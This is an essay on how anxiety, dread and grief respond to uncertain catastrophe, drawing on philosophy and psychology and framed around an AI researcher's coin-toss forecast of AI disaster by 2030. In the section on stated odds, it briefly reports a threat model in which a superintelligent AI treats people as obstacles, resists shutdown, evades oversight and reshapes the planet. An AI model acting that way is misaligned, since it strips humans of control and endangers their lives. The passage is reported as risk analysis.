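# Anxiety and Grief in the Face of Uncertain Catastrophe

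## What anxiety and grief are responses to

Anxiety and grief are two emotions people feel at the prospect of a catastrophe. Anxiety is an unpleasant emotion about a harm that a person thinks is possible but not certain. Grief is a prolonged response to losing someone or something that mattered in the person's life. Anxiety usually comes before a disaster and grief after it. But some people who expect a nuclear war, a ruined climate or a takeover by machines grieve in advance, as if the loss had already begun. It is not obvious what their grief is about or whether it makes sense.

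On Thanksgiving 2026, Nikola Jurkovic, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks, posted an open letter to his family. *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he put the chance of humanity's destruction or disempowerment before the end of 2030 at about a coin toss without a substantial and deliberate slowdown in the most advanced AI development. He added that he had never before spent the holiday doubting whether his family would still be alive a year later.

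Imagine two strangers, Daniel and Ruth, who read the same letter, with the same number in it, on the same evening. Daniel lies awake wondering what will happen. Ruth weeps because she has a young daughter and thinks of the girl's adult life as already gone.

### Danger and loss

Philosophers describe the difference between Daniel and Ruth in terms of an emotion's object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) explains Anthony Kenny's distinction between the particular object, which is what the emotion is about, and the formal object, which is the property the emotion ascribes to that object. People can fear a dog, an exam or a war, but to fear any of these is to take it as dangerous. To be sad about something is to take it as a loss. Daniel takes what AI may do as a danger, while Ruth takes her daughter's future as a loss.

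Fear and anxiety both concern danger, and there is no settled way to distinguish them. Clinicians usually do it by when the threat occurs. *Clinical features and genetic mechanisms of anxiety, fear, and avoidance* describes fear as an acute response to an immediate threat, with sweating, palpitations and an urge to escape, and anxiety as a more diffuse unease about the future, with worry and muscle tension. *From Uncertainty to Anxiety* adds certainty as a second criterion, with the threat relatively certain in fear and relatively uncertain in anxiety. Daniel is anxious by both criteria, though in ordinary speech he would say he was afraid.

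Brain imaging has not clearly separated fear from anxiety either, and the distinction may be partly a matter of vocabulary. In *A shared threat-anticipation circuit is dynamically engaged at different moments*, volunteers waited for a threat, sometimes knowing when it would arrive and sometimes not. Much the same circuit responded in both conditions. Its activity stayed high when the timing was unknown and surged when a known threat was close. *Fear, anxiety, and the extended amygdala* likewise found no evidence of a strict division of labour between the brain structures that some theories had assigned to one emotion or the other.

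Dread is the unpleasantness of waiting for a harm, and it does not require uncertainty. *Looking at Spillovers in the Mirror* describes an early study in which the economist George Loewenstein asked 30 undergraduates what they would pay to avoid an electric shock after various delays, ranging from none to ten years. On average, they would pay more to avoid a delayed shock than an immediate one, whereas standard theory predicts that people discount a distant harm. In *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013) studied choices between real shocks at different times, starting from the related oddity that people often seem to prefer to get pain over with.

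Economists treat this as a cost that accumulates during the wait. In a simplified version of the model in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, which sets probability aside, the total value of a harm of size x that arrives after a wait of T periods is

U = v(x) − σ · α · x · T

where v(x) is the (negative) value of the harm itself, α is how vividly the person imagines it, and σ is how strongly the person dislikes dreading things. With α at 0.05, ten periods of waiting for a harm of size 100 add a cost of 50 if σ is 1, and 100 if σ is 2. The harm has not changed at all. The formula leaves out a good deal (attention wanders, and people discount), but it shows why a catastrophe expected in 2030 can spoil 2027.

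Sadness and grief both concern loss. Sadness can pass in an afternoon, whereas grief lasts, and sadness is only one part of it. Grief also seems to involve a wish that cannot come true. The philosopher Donald Gustafson argued that a grieving person believes someone is dead and wants them to be alive, and he concluded that grief is irrational. Other philosophers reject his conclusion, but his description fits Ruth, who wants her daughter to grow up and believes she will not. Daniel wants the same for the people he loves and thinks it might still happen.

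### Appraisal, fittingness and hope

Two people can feel different emotions about the same letter. Psychologists explain this by appraisal, the judgement of a situation, often quick and unreflective, that gives rise to an emotion. Magda Arnold, who introduced the idea, held that people appraise events as good or bad, present or absent, and easy or hard to attain or avoid. Fear comes from appraising something as bad, absent but possible, and hard to avoid. If the same event is appraised as present, it looks like a loss. Richard Lazarus later proposed six dimensions, including coping potential (what the person can do about the event) and future expectancy (whether things are likely to get better or worse). Daniel and Ruth agree that the letter describes something terrible, but they seem to disagree about coping potential and future expectancy.

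A weakness of appraisal theory is that much of its evidence consists of people's reports of what they felt and how they saw the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes critics' objection that such reports may reveal only what people believe makes an emotion appropriate. If someone says "I was sad because I had lost something", the statement may describe what caused the sadness, or it may only reflect what the word "sad" means.

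An emotion can also be right or wrong about its object, and philosophers call this fittingness. Fear is fitting when its object is dangerous, and grief is fitting when its object is lost. The encyclopedia uses sharks to distinguish fittingness from being warranted by the evidence and from being useful. Fear of a real shark beside you in the water is fitting. Fear of a convincing remote-controlled replica is warranted by the evidence but unfitting, because the replica is harmless. Even fitting fear may not be useful, since panic may drown a swimmer whom the shark would have ignored. Whether grief is fitting and whether it does the griever any good are likewise separate questions, so "grieving now will do you no good" doesn't answer someone who claims that her grief is fitting.

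The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on hope gives what it calls the standard account, that to hope for something is to want it and believe it is possible but not certain. Nobody can rationally hope for what they know will not happen. Hopelessness is the belief that a bad outcome is certain and that nothing one does will change it, so it rules out hope.

But the standard account faces what philosophers call the despair objection, which is that two people can want the same outcome and think it equally likely, yet one hopes while the other despairs. Andrew Chignell explains that the hopeful person attends to the outcome as possible, while the despairing person attends to it as improbable. Ruth may have stopped believing in the coin toss and taken the catastrophe as certain, or she may accept the coin toss as Daniel does but be unable to look at anything except the losing side. An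 argument about probabilities could help in the first case, but it probably wouldn't in the second, since she already has the number right.

### Feeling now and forecasting a feeling

Daniel and Ruth both feel something now about a time that has not come. A friend who read the letter might remark calmly that it would be awful to live through such a thing, predicting an emotion without having it. In 2001, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues distinguished anticipatory emotions, which are immediate reactions to a risk, such as fear, anxiety and dread, from anticipated emotions, which a person expects to feel once the outcome is known. They observed that research on decisions had mostly considered the anticipated kind.

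Simply Psychology's *Anticipated & Anticipatory Emotions & Their Sensitivity to Depressive Symptoms* summarises a 2024 study by Clayton McClure and colleagues, who found that the feelings people have while imagining a future event correlate with the feelings they expect to have when it happens, but are weaker, especially for happy events. People seem to feel some of the expected emotion in advance.

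Human extinction breaks this link because nobody would be left to feel anything. Under a theory of choice based only on anticipated emotions, grief would count for more in the death of a dog than in the end of humanity. Any grief over extinction has to be anticipatory, felt before the loss has fully happened.

### How likely, how soon, and whether anyone can stop it

In his letter, Jurkovic addresses three questions that readers easily confuse: how probable the loss is, when it will come, and whether anyone can prevent it. He puts the probability at about one half and the date at the end of 2030. He also gave a 5 to 20 per cent chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027. On prevention, his estimate of one half holds only if nobody deliberately slows the technology down.

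That last condition is easily left out. The Deccan Chronicle headline *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) gives the probability and the date but doesn't mention the slowdown. Someone who reads only the headline would take the 50% risk as fixed, whereas the letter describes the risk if people carry on as they are.

A catastrophe's probability, timing and preventability can vary independently. Everyone's own death is certain and ultimately unpreventable, but its date is unknown. An untreated infection may be very likely to kill within the week but entirely curable. An asteroid might have a small chance of striking on a day that astronomers can name, with no means of deflecting it. Each combination tends to evoke a different emotion. A known date can allow dread, while an unknown one makes people more anxious, as experimenters cited in *Temporal Dynamics of Uncertainty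 Cause Anxiety and Avoidance* found using countdowns to a threat. Certainty makes sorrow more likely. Preventability matters separately from probability, because a person who thinks a disaster is 90 per cent likely but avoidable can still act to prevent it.

### The stated odds of an AI catastrophe

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Jurkovic's phrase "destroyed or disempowered" covers both. If humanity is disempowered, people survive but no longer decide what happens to them.

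The researchers who think advanced AI poses such a risk mostly worry about superintelligence, meaning systems that outperform humans at nearly every cognitive task, rather than today's chatbots. They also worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check the results. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, does not expect such a system to be malicious. IBTimes UK's *AI Expert Says He Stopped Saving for Retirement* reports his view that a system pursuing some objective could treat people as obstacles if they tried to limit it or shut it down. It could evade oversight, build its own infrastructure and reshape the planet until humans could no longer live there. Giving such a system goals compatible with human survival is known as the alignment problem, and nobody claims to have solved it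 for superintelligence.

Some of these researchers have estimated the risk. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". CBS News reported the remark in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Hubinger also wrote, in a post that Financial Express (2026) reproduces, that he thinks the risk from present models is low. Soares gave a much higher estimate in October. "More than 50% that we don't have a decade at this point", he said in an interview quoted in Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*, adding that he has not paid into his retirement account for about ten years. He does not think catastrophe is inevitable, and he wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI.

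These figures measure different things. Hubinger's is a lower bound on the probability that everyone dies within ten years. Jurkovic's also includes disempowerment, covers only four years, and assumes no slowdown. All of them are credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities, and none is based on a record of past cases. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who puts the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent over a few decades, has said that his number is a gut feeling.

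Other experts reject the whole line of thought. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, wrote that "There is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lies with the people who control the technology. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, concluded that an AI system would need four distinct capabilities to threaten extinction, and that such a threat would develop slowly enough for humanity to respond. Much of the disagreement is about whether it would develop slowly, because a runaway process of self-improvement, which nobody has observed, would remove the time to respond. Still, in an AI Impacts survey, 51 per cent of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or severe disempowerment.

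### Why catastrophe is an unusual object

Most of what people fear or mourn has happened to somebody before. A patient waiting for a biopsy can ask how often such lumps are cancer, and anyone can ask a widow what widowhood is like. Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can describe what it was like, and there is no past frequency from which to work out the odds. This is one reason why informed people's estimates range from zero to more than a half. Nuclear weapons, however, have destroyed two cities, and people have already lost places they loved to a warming climate, so grief over either can be about actual losses.

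Extinction would also leave no mourners. After an ordinary death, survivors grieve with the help of funerals and one another's company. Anyone who mourns humanity as a whole would have to do so beforehand, without a body and among neighbours who mostly think that nothing has happened. Disempowerment, by contrast, would leave survivors who could grieve after the loss.

The loss may also never be confirmed in advance. When a biopsy result comes back, the patient's anxiety gives way to relief or to something worse, but Daniel has no such test. If he and Ruth are both alive and free on New Year's Day 2031, that won't refute the coin-toss odds, since a good outcome was as likely as a bad one. If governments have slowed the technology down by then, Jurkovic's forecast will remain untested, because it assumed they wouldn't.

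## How certainty of loss turns fear into sorrow

According to an old rule in philosophy, people fear an evil while they are unsure whether it will happen, and feel sorrow once they are certain it will. This would explain why Daniel lies awake while Ruth weeps. The philosophers who stated the rule disagreed about why it holds. An evil may cause sorrow because it has become certain, because it has arrived, or because nobody can escape it any longer. These usually happen together. When a sick man dies, for example, his death becomes certain, present and irreversible at once. But a catastrophe can seem certain years before it arrives, or be beyond anyone's control while it still has only an even chance of happening.

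### Aristotle and the hope of escape

In the *Rhetoric*, his guide to persuasive speaking, Aristotle defined fear as a pain or disturbance that comes from picturing a destructive or painful evil ahead. The evil must be great and seem close. Everyone knows that they will die, he observed, but the thought doesn't trouble them while death is a long way off. The frightened person must also have "some faint expectation of escape". Men nearly dead from flogging have none, and Aristotle thought they stop caring about the future.

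His argument for this last condition is that fear sets people thinking about what they can do, and nobody thinks about what to do when things are hopeless, so people who have lost all hope are not afraid. The argument concerns control rather than the odds. A shipwrecked sailor who gives himself one chance in fifty of reaching the shore may still be thinking hard about how to do it.

But many frightened people have nothing to decide. A woman waiting for the result of a biopsy can't change what the laboratory will find, and she is afraid anyway. Perhaps she could escape by luck, and Aristotle's phrase is loose enough to cover that, but his argument doesn't support that reading, since she isn't deliberating about anything.

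Aristotle also explains only when fear stops. He doesn't claim that grief replaces it, and his flogged men seem numb rather than sad.

### The Stoics on present and future evils

In *Tusculan Disputations*, Cicero reports that the Stoics sorted disturbances of the mind by whether a thing seems good or evil and whether it is present or still to come. In their scheme, a present good causes elation and a future one causes craving, while a present evil causes grief and a future one causes fear. Fear and grief therefore have the same objects, and people grieve when the thing they feared arrives. Cicero inferred that anyone free of grief would also be free of fear.

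The Stoics held that emotions depend on opinions, and they distinguished grief from fear by whether the person believes an evil is present or still to come. In Cicero's account, grief is a fresh opinion that an evil is present and that the mind is right to sink under it. Fear is the opinion that an approaching evil will be unbearable. Ruth would count as grieving because she sees the loss of her daughter as present, even though the girl is asleep in the next room.

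The Stoics disapproved of both fear and grief, but they recognized a sensible counterpart only to fear. They called it caution, by which a wise person avoids harm calmly and for good reasons. Grief had no counterpart because they believed that no present evil affects a wise person. A Stoic could therefore approve of taking precautions against a catastrophe but not of mourning one.

Time can't be the whole explanation, even within the scheme. When Cicero lists the varieties of each emotion, he puts despair under grief and defines it as grief without any hope of better things to come. Despair is plainly about the future, but it belongs with grief because the despairing person has no doubt left.

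Later writers often kept the simpler version. The English hymn writer Isaac Watts held that people suffer an evil in advance by fearing it, that the fear often hurts more than the evil does, and that their hopes and fears turn into grief when the evil comes.

### Spinoza and Hume on doubt

In the seventeenth century, Spinoza defined fear as an inconstant pain at the idea of something past or future whose outcome we doubt to some extent. He defined despair as pain at the idea of something past or future when no cause for doubt remains. Neither definition depends on whether the event is past or future, so a person can fear something that has already happened, as long as she doesn't know how it turned out.

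Spinoza could still explain why the Stoics thought time mattered. Someone who no longer doubts that a thing will happen pictures it as if it were present, so it affects her much as a present thing would. He also distinguished having no doubt from being certain. He thought people can never be absolutely certain how a particular event will turn out, but they may well stop doubting it. This seems right about Ruth, who neither has nor claims to have proof that her daughter will die young.

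Spinoza's definitions imply that there is no fear without hope. A person who doubts whether a disaster will come must be imagining something that would prevent it, and to that extent she feels pleasure. So Daniel's fear includes some hope, even if he hardly notices it at three in the morning.

In *Of the direct passions*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume kept the idea of a mixture and tried to explain how it forms. When an evil is uncertain, the imagination jumps between the possible outcomes. Imagining the bad outcome produces a moment of grief, and imagining the good one produces a moment of joy. But passions change more slowly than thoughts. Hume compared the mind to a stringed instrument, on which one note is still sounding when the next begins. The grief and joy therefore blend into fear or hope, depending on which outcome is more likely.

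As the evil grows more probable, grief makes up more of the blend, until the joy disappears and only grief is left. There is no point at which fear suddenly stops. Hume also thought that the agitation is greatest when the chances are equal, because the mind then has the least to rest on. A small model, which is not Hume's own, shows why this might be so. Suppose that the imagination looks at the bad outcome as often as its probability p would suggest, and that each look is independent of the one before. The share of looks that land on the opposite side from the previous look is

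S = 2p(1 − p)

When p is 0.5, half of the looks switch from one outcome to the other. The share falls to 18 per cent at 0.9 and about 2 per cent at 0.99. It is also 18 per cent at 0.1, but then most of the looks are at the good outcome and the person is hopeful. Hume would expect the mind to be least settled in the case of Jurkovic's coin toss. He would expect Daniel's sleepless night at those odds, but would need some further explanation for Ruth's tears.

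The model leaves out how bad the outcome is. Hume thought a terrible outcome could frighten us even when it was unlikely. He wrote that nobody in the least danger of torture can think about it without trembling, because a single glimpse of a very great evil affects us as much as several glimpses of a smaller one. Someone who thinks human extinction has a one in a hundred chance of happening could therefore be as frightened as someone who thinks he will probably lose his job.

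Hume's wording varied on how much certainty grief requires. In the *Treatise*, he says grief comes from an evil that is "certain or probable", yet a few paragraphs later he claims that a merely probable evil always causes fear. In his *Dissertation on the Passions* (1757), he wrote "certain or very probable" instead. The later wording fits his account of the blend better. Under it, a forecaster who thinks a catastrophe 90 per cent likely can also feel mostly grief without pretending to know that it will happen.

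### Gordon on what a person has to know

The philosopher Robert Gordon set a stricter condition. *The Structure of Emotions* (Gordon, 2003; first published in 1987) divides emotions by what a person must know to have them. Gordon called sorrow, regret, anger and most others factive, because they require knowledge. A neighbour who says that Ruth is sad that her daughter has died implies that the daughter is dead. If he thinks Ruth is mistaken, he will probably say instead that she is sad because she believes her daughter has died. Fear, hope, worry and terror form a much smaller group, which Gordon called epistemic. These require the person to be uncertain.

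For Gordon, a belief that is true only by luck is not enough for a factive emotion. This has an odd consequence for anyone who mourns in advance. Ruth's daughter is alive, and nobody knows that she will die young. So on Gordon's view Ruth cannot be sad that her daughter has lost her adult life, and is only in a sad state caused by a belief.

This is hard to accept as an account of what Ruth feels, since she would weep in the same way if her belief were true and well founded. Gordon faced a similar difficulty over Othello, who kills his wife because of an affair that never took place. By Gordon's test, Othello isn't furious about the affair, though most people who have seen the play would say he is. Conviction seems to be enough for the emotion, as Spinoza held. Whether an emotion that rests on a false conviction is fitting is a separate question.

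Gordon's own example of two farmers shows a different weakness in his account of fear. Neither farmer knows whether it will rain, and both know that a drought will damage their crops. One fears that it won't rain and may buy irrigation equipment. The other hopes that it will and does little. Gordon used the example to argue that fear can explain what a person does even if he has no belief about what will happen. But the farmers have the same wish and the same uncertainty, so uncertainty can't explain why only one of them is afraid. Perhaps the fearful farmer thinks rain less likely, in which case his fear does rest on a belief. Or perhaps he dwells on the drought, like Chignell's despairing person.

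Gordon also distinguished wishing from wanting. To want something, in his sense, is to be ready to do something about it, while a person can wish for what nobody can bring about. If Gustafson's griever only wishes that the dead person were alive, she isn't making the mistake of pursuing something impossible.

### The prisoner, the plane and the missing son

Hume himself raised the hardest case against the rule. A man sentenced to the rack is held in a strong, well-guarded prison with no means of escape. He knows what is coming, so by the rule he should feel grief, but he trembles with fear.

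Hume answered that some evils are too terrible for the mind to keep in view. The prisoner pictures the rack and recoils, but the picture comes back, and this wavering produces a passion much like fear even though he has no doubt about what will happen. The answer is ingenious, but if the wavering causes the fear, whether or not anything is uncertain, then a sufficiently terrible evil can go on causing fear however certain it becomes. Few things are more terrible than the death of everyone, so on Hume's own account a person who was sure it was coming might never settle into sorrow.

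A simpler explanation is that the prisoner trembles because the rack is still ahead of him. The torture is just as certain on the night after it as on the night before, and on neither night can he do anything about it. Afterwards he may be in agony, and may grieve for the use of his hands, but he no longer trembles at that session on the rack. Only the time has changed, so his trembling must depend on the torture being still to come. His state beforehand is dread, which Loewenstein's undergraduates were willing to pay to avoid. Aristotle would have to deny that the man is afraid, or else suspect that he secretly hopes for a reprieve.

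It also matters that the rack mainly threatens pain, which a person gets through, whereas a loss remains. The prisoner, certain of both, could lie in his cell dreading the pain and grieving for the trade he will never practise again. Certainty seems to allow sorrow without removing dread, at least when the evil includes suffering as well as loss.

In the opposite case, the event is over but its outcome is still in doubt. *Fear of the Past* (Bordini and Torrengo, 2022) discusses a person who fears that their mother was on an airliner that crashed a couple of hours ago. The mother is already either safe or dead, and no one can change that, so doubt alone seems to keep the fear going. If the airline confirms that she was on board, the fear will give way to grief. Hume had already written that an event may be settled in itself yet uncertain to our judgement, and that this uncertainty unsettles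 the imagination just as real chance does.

Bordini and Torrengo think that time still matters to fear. They hold that to find something dangerous is to be aware of a harm it may still cause, so fear can be about the past only if it also concerns the future in some way. When a traveller on a plane suddenly fears that he left a burner on, the future harm is easy to identify, because his house may burn down. It is harder to identify in the mother's case, since whatever happened to her has already happened. Presumably it is a harm to her child, who may soon receive a telephone call and then have to live without her, and if so, the fear is partly about a bereavement still to come.

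The cases can be arranged by time and certainty:

| | Certain | In doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Already happened** | Grief (the widow) | Fear (the mother and the plane) |
| **Still to come** | Dread, sometimes with grief (the prisoner) | Fear (Daniel) |

Every case except the widow's involves fear or something very like it. People can stay afraid of a harm that is uncertain or still in the future, and an expected catastrophe is always in the future.

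Relatives of missing people pose a different problem for the rule that fear turns into sorrow once a loss is certain, because they seem to grieve while still in doubt. Suppose a young man goes out one morning and doesn't come home. A year later his mother is grieving, though she sincerely believes he could walk in tomorrow. Under the rule, she should only be afraid for him. Hers is an ambiguous loss, one that nobody can confirm or resolve.

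She may have stopped doubting without admitting it, which Spinoza's distinction would allow. But it seems more likely that she grieves for one thing and fears another. She has already lost a year of his company, and that loss is certain, so she can grieve for it as the widow does. His death is still in doubt, so she fears it. Control matters too. While she is still putting up posters and telephoning hospitals, she has something to deliberate about, and Aristotle would expect her to keep some hope. Giving up the search won't change the odds that he is alive, but if she does, she may well feel that she has lost him.

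Ruth could be in a similar position. Before she read the letter, she took it for granted that her daughter would grow up. She has lost that confidence, whatever happens in 2030. Some of what she feels may be grief for it, and no argument about the odds would show that she was mistaken to grieve.

Another of Hume's examples suggests that probability, time and control don't fully determine whether someone feels fear or grief. A reliable messenger tells a father that one of his sons has died suddenly, but not which. The loss is certain, in the past and beyond the father's control, so by those three criteria he should grieve. Yet Hume thought his feelings would not settle into grief until he knew which son had died. Someone convinced that machines will take over, but unsure whether they will kill people or merely rule them, might be unsettled in the same way.

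In the other example, a man has left a sick friend and worries about him more than he would at the bedside. He couldn't help if he were there, and he is no judge of illness, so being there wouldn't make him any more certain of the outcome. But he would see many small details of his friend's condition, which would give his mind something to fix on.

### Appraisals, losses and dangers

The philosophers relied on examples like these and on their own experience. Psychologists have since questioned larger numbers of people, and their results support the rule more clearly for fear than for sadness.

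In 1985 Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked students to recall times when they had felt each of fifteen emotions and to rate how the situation had looked at the time. Fear was associated with uncertainty, as the rule predicts. Sadness was most distinctively associated with a sense that circumstances, rather than any person, were in control. Certainty distinguished sadness much less clearly than uncertainty distinguished fear. These results seem to fit Aristotle's emphasis on whether anything can be done better than they fit Hume's view. However, the students made their ratings from memory, and the usual objection to self-reports of appraisal applies.

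In a study published in 1981, Robert Finlay-Jones and George Brown interviewed young women attending a general practice in London and rated the serious events in their recent lives for how much loss and how much danger each involved. Women who had become depressed were more likely to have suffered a severe loss, and women who had developed an anxiety disorder were more likely to have faced a severe danger. Those with both conditions had often experienced both kinds of event.

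This is probably the closest clinical research comes to the philosophers' rule, but the evidence has limits. People who are already ill may remember the past year differently, and many events combine loss with danger, as when a husband is diagnosed with cancer. Depression also differs from grief, so evidence about depression applies to grief only where the two share a cause. A widow may be certain that her husband is dead and grieve deeply without becoming depressed, because she still expects something good from the rest of her own life.

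### From helplessness to hopelessness

The most detailed psychological version of the rule came from research on learned helplessness. Martin Seligman proposed that people become depressed when they learn that what they do makes no difference to what happens to them. Abramson (2002) describes a later account, hopelessness theory, as the successor to Seligman's. In 1990 Lauren Alloy and colleagues extended this line of thought to anxiety with their helplessness-hopelessness theory, to explain why anxiety and depression so often occur together.

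The theory depends on two expectations, one about whether the person can control an important outcome and the other about whether the outcome will be bad. It describes three states, and a person may pass from one to the next:

1. She doubts whether she can control the outcome. Alloy and colleagues called this uncertain helplessness, and it produces anxiety. She is alert and keeps looking for something that will work.
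2. She becomes convinced that she can't control the outcome, but she still doesn't know whether it will be bad. She is now in a mixed state, anxious about what may happen and depressed by her own helplessness.
3. She becomes certain that the bad outcome will happen as well. This is hopelessness, and it produces depression. She has nothing left to be anxious about, according to the theory, because she has nothing left to find out.

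A student facing an exam might go through all three. In March she isn't sure studying will help. By May she has decided it won't, though she might still pass if the right questions come up. The night before, she is sure she will fail.

Probability and control have different effects here, though the philosophers tended to treat them as one. Losing control is enough to cause some depression, but the anxiety ends only when the person is certain of the outcome. Time plays no part, except that the bad outcome is normally still in the future.

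The mixed state may best describe an ordinary reader of Jurkovic's letter. He probably thinks he can do nothing about the development of AI, and he has just read that the odds are about even. If the theory is right, he will feel some of what Daniel feels and some of what Ruth feels. Jurkovic's condition about a slowdown doesn't obviously help him, because governments and companies would have to bring the slowdown about, and almost everyone who worries about a preventable catastrophe can be powerless to prevent it.

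If the theory is right, anxiety should usually come before depression, since people generally try to control an outcome before they conclude that they can't. Anxiety without depression should be fairly common, because many people doubt their control without ever becoming certain that they have none. Depression without any anxiety should be rarer, because it requires certainty about the outcome as well as about the lack of control.

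*Learned helplessness, depression, and anxiety* (1975) reports an experiment that bears on this last point, though it came well before the theory. The researchers had planned to compare students who were depressed, anxious, both or neither, but they found virtually no students who were depressed without being anxious. They went ahead with the other three groups and asked the students to estimate their chances of success at a task of skill or a task of chance.

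The experiment was based on the idea that people who think their ability matters should change their estimates as they succeed or fail at a task of skill, while people who think nothing they do makes a difference should change them less. The students who were both depressed and anxious changed their estimates less than the students who were only anxious. In the task of chance, where ability was irrelevant, these two groups behaved alike. So a sense of helplessness went with depression rather than with anxiety, which fits the move from anxiety to depression. But if anxiety comes from doubting one's control, one might have expected the anxious students to differ from the calm ones in the task of skill, and they did not differ in either task.

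Clinical figures also show a large overlap between depression and anxiety, though a less extreme one. Ronald Kessler and colleagues reported in 2007 that 57.5 per cent of people with major depression also met the criteria for an anxiety disorder over a twelve-month period. This doesn't really conflict with the shortage of purely depressed students in 1975, because a person can be quite anxious without meeting the criteria for a diagnosis. But pure depression is evidently not as rare among patients as it seemed to be in that experiment.

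Other theories also predict the overlap, so it doesn't show that this theory is correct. Lee Anna Clark and David Watson, for example, proposed that anxiety and depression share a large component of general distress, while a lack of pleasure is specific to depression and bodily arousal is specific to anxiety. On their account, the two would often occur together even if nobody passed from doubt to certainty. Researchers can better tell the theories apart by following the same people over time, and recording what they expect as well as how they feel, than by counting how many have both conditions.

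There is also some reason to question the third state, in which certainty ends anxiety. Regina Miranda and Douglas Mennin (2007) studied certainty about pessimistic predictions in depression and in generalised anxiety disorder, a condition of persistent worry. *Contributions of fixed mindsets and hopelessness to anxiety and depressive symptoms* cites their work and later research by Alloy's group for the claim that hopelessness is an established risk factor for internalising disorders, a family that includes both anxiety and depression. If hopelessness simply replaced anxiety with depression, it would be strange for it to raise the risk of both. People who score high on hopelessness may rarely be certain in the strict sense the theory requires, and so may be in the mixed state. Or they may be both certain and frightened, like the man waiting for the rack.

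## Why not knowing is distressing, and whether bad news is easier to bear

If doubt keeps anxiety going, bad news might sometimes be a relief. People waiting for test results often say they would rather hear the worst than go on waiting. Any firm answer should help if they are distressed by not knowing, but it may make things worse if they are distressed by the approaching harm itself.

### How uncertainty produces anxiety

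Grupe and Nitschke (2013), in *Uncertainty and Anticipation in Anxiety*, argue that uncertainty is distressing because it makes preparing harder. A farmer who knows a storm will come on Thursday can bring his animals in on Wednesday night. If it might come any day this month, he must either keep them in for weeks or risk losing some. Much of his effort will probably be wasted, and it still may not be enough.

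Anxiety is useful when it is in proportion to how likely and serious the threat is. Grupe and Nitschke show how it can go wrong through the example of two neighbours, Pete and Paul, who hear rustling and banging outside their houses one night. Pete reminds himself that the area has few burglaries and that such noises have never meant anything before. He turns the television down to listen, but notices that his alarm is silent and his doors are locked. Then he goes downstairs, sees rubbish strewn around the bins, blames a raccoon and falls asleep. Paul, who has generalised anxiety disorder, immediately pictures burglars. He listens to every creak in the floorboards, never notices the silent alarm, and locks his bedroom door instead of going to look.

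Paul overestimates the threat, and he watches only for signs of danger, so he finds more to be frightened of. But the lasting harm comes from locking the door, because he never finds out about the raccoon and will be more likely to assume the worst the next time he hears a noise.

Paul might get the odds right if someone asked him for a number. Grupe and Nitschke report that anxious people tend to overestimate threats when they answer in words such as "very likely", but the few studies that asked for exact figures did not find this bias. People with generalised anxiety disorder also felt that bad events were more likely than their own considered estimates implied. This may be another reason why two readers who accept the same coin-toss odds can feel so differently about them.

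Daniel can't check his fear as Pete did by inspecting the bins, so he might reason as well as Pete and still lie awake. Pete can learn something about his street from a quiet night, but Daniel learns very little from another year without a catastrophe, because most people who fear one by 2030 expected to get through 2027. Informed people are also so divided over the odds that nobody can say with much confidence that his anxiety is out of proportion.

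*The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* objects that Grupe and Nitschke never explicitly say why uncertainty causes anxiety. This seems slightly harsh, since they do say that it interferes with preparation. But that doesn't explain the anxiety of the woman waiting for a biopsy result, who has nothing to prepare. Their account explains why uncertainty puts people at a disadvantage better than why it feels bad when nobody can do anything about it.

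### Intolerance of uncertainty

Some people find not knowing hard to bear whatever the odds. Psychologists call this lasting tendency intolerance of uncertainty. Someone with a strong tendency may worry as much about a 2 per cent chance of missing a flight as about a 30 per cent chance, because they cannot rule it out in either case.

As its full title indicates, *From Uncertainty to Anxiety* treats intolerance of uncertainty as a link between being uncertain and becoming anxious. *Transdiagnostic physiological correlates of unpredictable threat anticipation* cites a series of studies that found high levels of this trait across anxiety-related disorders. Those findings don't establish whether the intolerance or the anxiety came first, and years of anxiety could well make a person less tolerant of uncertainty.

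Overestimating a threat and being unable to tolerate uncertainty are different problems, although they often occur together. *Towards a model of uncertainty distress in the context of Coronavirus (COVID-19)* points out that Grupe and Nitschke link them to partly different brain circuits, with the anterior insula involved in both. Better figures may calm someone who overestimates a danger, but they may not calm someone who can't tolerate uncertainty, because they still leave him with a probability.

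This helps explain how worry sustains itself. Paul starts with burglars and asks himself what he would do if they came upstairs, then what he would do if the telephone didn't work. Every answer raises another question because he can't be certain about the future, and "probably fine" isn't enough to let him stop. When nothing has happened by morning, he may put this down to luck or to his own watchfulness, and either way he doesn't learn whether the danger was real. Grupe and Nitschke add that anxious thinking probably becomes stronger with practice, and compare it to a concert pianist's daily hours at the keyboard.

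Looking for reassurance can have the same result. If Daniel gets up at three in the morning to read other forecasts, he will find that they conflict. He then has to decide which to believe, and goes back to bed with more to be unsure about than before.

### Snakes under rocks

Most early experiments compared completely predictable threats with completely unpredictable ones. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) also studied threats that were partly predictable. They recruited 45 healthy volunteers aged 19 to 35. Each volunteer completed 320 trials, seeing a picture of one of two rocks each time and guessing whether there was a snake underneath. If there was, the volunteer received a painful shock to the left hand, regardless of the guess. A correct guess earned five pence.

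The two rocks had opposite odds, so when one hid a snake nine times in ten, the other hid one once in ten. The experimenters changed the odds without warning every 26 to 38 trials, making the rocks highly informative (90/10), moderately informative (70/30) or useless (50/50). Volunteers therefore had to keep learning, and they guessed correctly 68 per cent of the time. Every few trials they moved a marker along a line to show how stressed they felt. The researchers also measured sweating in 37 of them and pupil size in 22.

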